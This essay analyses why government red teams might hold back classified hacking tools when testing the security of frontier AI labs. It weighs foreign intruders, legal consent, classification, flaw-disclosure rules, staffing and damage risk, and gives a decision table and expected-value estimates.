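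*Water sector passes, government sector fails* (Starks, 2026) reports that the team also gained initial access to the other organisation, a water company. But the defenders took each affected machine off the network within 20 minutes. GRC Report says this forced CISA to switch to an "assumed-breach" test, in which the team starts from inside. The team then took over the Windows network, according to IntelFusions.

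The water company test is relevant because ordinary methods had stopped working there, which is when better tools would help most. The published accounts describe testers switching to simulated access and don't mention secret tools. But CISA's job is defence, so it may have no secret tools to withhold.

Even with these gaps, the cases suggest that government teams use modest tools on many kinds of targets, not only AI labs. Fear of hidden intruders could still be a reason, because government and infrastructure networks can be compromised too. In 2020, for example, Russian intelligence broke into the networks of several federal agencies through SolarWinds software.

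### Permission from the lab and others

CISA can test a federal agency uninvited, but it can test a company only on request, and an AI lab might not ask. In the RAND study *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025) think labs may hesitate because testers could see their intellectual property, disrupt their work or find weaknesses that invite more government scrutiny. The fear of scrutiny has probably grown since then, because the NSA now reviews unreleased models, which VandeHei compares to a secret regulatory regime.

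The lab's consent would also not cover everyone a test affects. Many labs rent computers from cloud companies, which would have to agree to any attack on their own systems. Labs also store the conversations of customers who have not agreed to a test. CISA's team obtained personal information from the servers it entered at the federal agency. CISA also says that ordinary tests rarely follow an attack from one organisation into another, partly because of network ownership and legal agreements.

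These legal limits better explain which networks a team may enter than which tools it may use there. An agreement that lets the NSA break into a server could allow it to use secret exploits as well as public ones. The limits also don't rule out every test of a private company. Mitch and colleagues report that the NSA already offers defence contractors free penetration tests, which are attempts to break into a network with permission. Some AI labs might now qualify for these tests. In May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies, including OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, to make their AI available on classified systems, according to Just Security's *AI-Cyber Operations*.

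### Classified tools and undisclosed flaws

Some of the NSA's best tools have long been highly classified, VandeHei notes, and a lab's computers belong to a company where most employees have no clearance. That alone can't prevent the NSA from using the tools, because it also installs implants on foreign computers, whose owners have no clearance either. The bigger difficulty is explaining the test afterward. CISA spent months explaining its methods to the federal agency's defenders, but the NSA could explain a classified implant only to people with clearances.

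Google already handles classified information, but newer labs may lack the means to do so, according to Mitch and colleagues. Employees with clearances would need a secure room to discuss the findings and could not share them freely with colleagues. This may become less of an obstacle as the labs do more classified work. The labs can also keep a secret with the government. In the summer of 2026, they began private talks with the administration about weaknesses in encryption, and VandeHei reports that they kept the secret for months.

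An agency can also make a test more realistic without using its own secret tools. Some government red teams draw on classified intelligence about how Chinese and Russian hackers work, Mitch and colleagues say, and the Defense Department's Cyber Assessment Program works with several intelligence agencies to do this. This may be the better method, because a lab needs to know whether it would notice a Chinese implant, and the NSA's best implant might look quite different. An agency could therefore leave out its own tools simply because they would imitate the wrong attacker.

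The Vulnerabilities Equities Process is a further obstacle to using zero-days in these tests. Under its charter, which the White House published in 2017, agencies submit newly discovered flaws to a board, which decides whether to disclose each one to the software's maker or keep it secret for government use. Testing a lab with a flaw the board has kept secret could undo that decision, since the lab's analysts might work out the flaw and report it.

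On a larger scale, the Shadow Brokers' leak alerted firewall and router makers to flaws that they then had to fix, according to The Intercept's *The NSA Was Hacked, Snowden Documents Confirm* (2016). But the board deals only with flaws, so its decisions give an agency no reason to withhold an implant, which may not depend on any flaw once installed.

### Scarce operators and fragile systems

Unlike software, which the NSA can copy, an operator can work in only one place at a time. Mitch and colleagues report that government red teams have chronic trouble recruiting and keeping staff, that demand for them within the Defense Department is high, and that government cuts in 2025 reduced CISA's red team. The SilentShield test took about eight months, and an NSA operator who spent that long at an AI lab would have less time for missions abroad.

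Scarcity explains why such tests might be rare. It explains less well why a team that was already at the lab would leave its best tools behind. Scarcity could still be the reason if the only people trained to use those tools were busy with foreign targets.

A test can also damage the systems it is meant to protect. At the federal agency, a bug in one of CISA's implants generated 8 GB of network traffic in an afternoon. A similar fault in a training cluster might interrupt a run, and Banerjee and Aarne warn that attacking a live run could waste millions of dollars' worth of computing. The lab might struggle to recover such a loss, because the Federal Tort Claims Act lets people sue the government for some negligence by its employees but exempts many policy decisions. The lab would therefore want the test agreement to settle who pays.

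The risk of damage is a good reason to keep testers away from a live training run, but a weak reason to withhold an agency's best tools in particular. An implant that has run unnoticed on foreign computers for years is probably more reliable than one written last month for the test.

A simpler explanation is that the team may not need its best tools. In the tests that CISA published, teams relied mostly on old passwords, unpatched software and careless settings. A 2023 NSA and CISA advisory that Mitch and colleagues cite drew on many government tests of large organisations and also focused on common configuration mistakes. A team that gets in with a stolen password does not have to decide whether to risk exposing a zero-day. This explanation would not apply to a lab that the team could not enter with ordinary tools.

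### What each explanation predicts

Someone who could see an agency's decisions could compare these explanations by watching which changes led it to use better tools.

| Main reason for withholding | What should lead the agency to use better tools | What should make little difference |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden foreign access | A credible search that finds nothing, or a clean, isolated setting | New limits on what the lab's security software uploads |
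| Exposure through vendors and sharing | Local-only telemetry, and a contact who can hold back warnings | A clean search |
| Legal limits | Wider consent or a new law | A clean search or local-only telemetry |
| Classification | Cleared staff and a secure room at the lab | A clean search |
| Rules on disclosing flaws | For exploits, a decision to report the flaw anyway | Any change to the lab's network |
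| Scarce operators | More staff or fewer foreign missions | Any change to the lab's network |
| Damage to live systems | A replica, even one that an intruder could watch | A clean search of the live network |
| Simpler methods suffice | A lab that ordinary tools cannot enter | A clean search of a lab that they can |

Some of these changes tend to happen together, which makes the results hard to interpret. A clean, isolated replica removes the intruder, the vendor's uploads and the danger to live systems, so an agency that used its best tools there might have been worried about any of the three. Searching the lab's live network for intruders would be more informative, provided that the telemetry settings, the test agreement and the available staff stayed the same. If the search found none and the agency then brought better tools, fear of intruders had probably been holding it back.

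If the agency still withheld its tools after a search found no intruders, fear of intruders might still have been one of its reasons. Suppose its counterintelligence staff object to using an implant because a rival may be watching, and its lawyers object because the agreement doesn't allow it. Either objection is enough to block the implant. A clean search might satisfy the counterintelligence staff, but the lawyers would still refuse. Their refusal would show that hidden access was not the only reason, but it could still have been one of them. The counterintelligence staff might also distrust the search, since the most skilled intruders are the most likely to escape it.

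### The best case for hidden access as the main reason

The leaked Territorial Dispute scripts that The Intercept described are some direct evidence that the NSA has worried about rivals watching it. No comparable public evidence shows that legal limits or a staff shortage made the NSA hold back a tool in a test.

An agency and a lab could also deal with many of the other obstacles by agreement. They could widen the consent, arrange clearances and decide who would pay for damage. But they can't make an agreement with an intruder neither has found. A foreign service is also a more dangerous recipient than a security vendor, because it could use the tool as well as learn to detect it.

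However, the scripts are also evidence against this explanation. The NSA wrote them for machines it had broken into abroad. It knew rivals might be on those machines too, but it took precautions and attacked anyway. If the risk of a rival watching keeps the agency's best tools out of an AI lab, the lab must differ from those foreign targets in some other way.

The most obvious difference is that an operation abroad produces intelligence the agency wants, while a test mainly helps the lab. The agency might therefore accept a 7% chance of losing a tool in an operation but refuse the same risk in a test. Its fear of intruders would be real in both cases, but the test's smaller benefit would explain the refusal.

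Hidden access could be a stronger reason for restraint at a lab than at a foreign target, though the other reasons still apply. A leading lab may attract more skilled spies than most foreign targets do. A lab test also has a written agreement and a schedule, which an informer could pass to a rival, while an operator abroad can choose when to act and leave without explanation.

### Hidden access as one reason among several

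In the earlier worked example, using the $100 million tool was worthwhile if ordinary tools failed more than about 2.7% of the time. Without any hidden access, the chance of exposure would fall from 6.9% to about 4%, and using the tool would be worthwhile if ordinary tools failed more than about 1.6% of the time. By this rough estimate, hidden access would change the decision only if ordinary tools failed between about 1.6% and 2.7% of the time.

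Hidden access therefore changes the decision only at labs where ordinary tools fail between 1.6% and 2.7% of the time. The agency should withhold its tool at labs with a lower failure rate, even if it knows there is no intruder, and use it at labs with a higher rate, despite the risk of exposing it.

The range is wider for a more valuable tool or a higher estimate of hidden access:

| Value of the tool | Chance of hidden access | Failure rates at which hidden access decides the matter |
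|---|---|---|
| $100 million | 30% | 1.6% to 2.7% |
| $100 million | 95% | 1.6% to 5.2% |
| $1 billion | 30% | 16% to 27% |
| $1 billion | 95% | 16% to 52% |

An official who is responsible for a billion-dollar tool and believes foreign services are almost certainly inside the labs could therefore reasonably treat hidden access as the deciding reason for withholding it at many labs. If the tool were cheaper, or the official thought foreign access less likely, this risk would seldom decide the matter. These figures also leave out the law, classification and staffing, any of which might prevent the agency from using the tool before anyone estimated the chance of exposure.

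### What outsiders can decide

In published cases, government teams have used modest tools against targets other than AI labs, so the danger of spies in those labs cannot be the only reason for using them. Teams used such tools against military networks in 1997, and against a water company and a government services organisation in the tests published in 2026. An agency that did the same at an AI lab would be following a familiar practice, and might have no more specific reason than that simple methods usually work.

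Outsiders cannot tell whether the NSA has ever had to decide about using its best tools at an AI lab, or what it would consider in deciding. A public statement from an official would help only a little, because an official might blame the risk of foreign spies when a shortage of staff, a less respectable reason, kept the agency from helping. Internal documents would be better evidence, especially a request to use a particular tool in a test and the reasons for approving or refusing it. The best evidence would be two decisions about the same tool at similar labs, if investigators had thoroughly searched only one of the labs for intruders.
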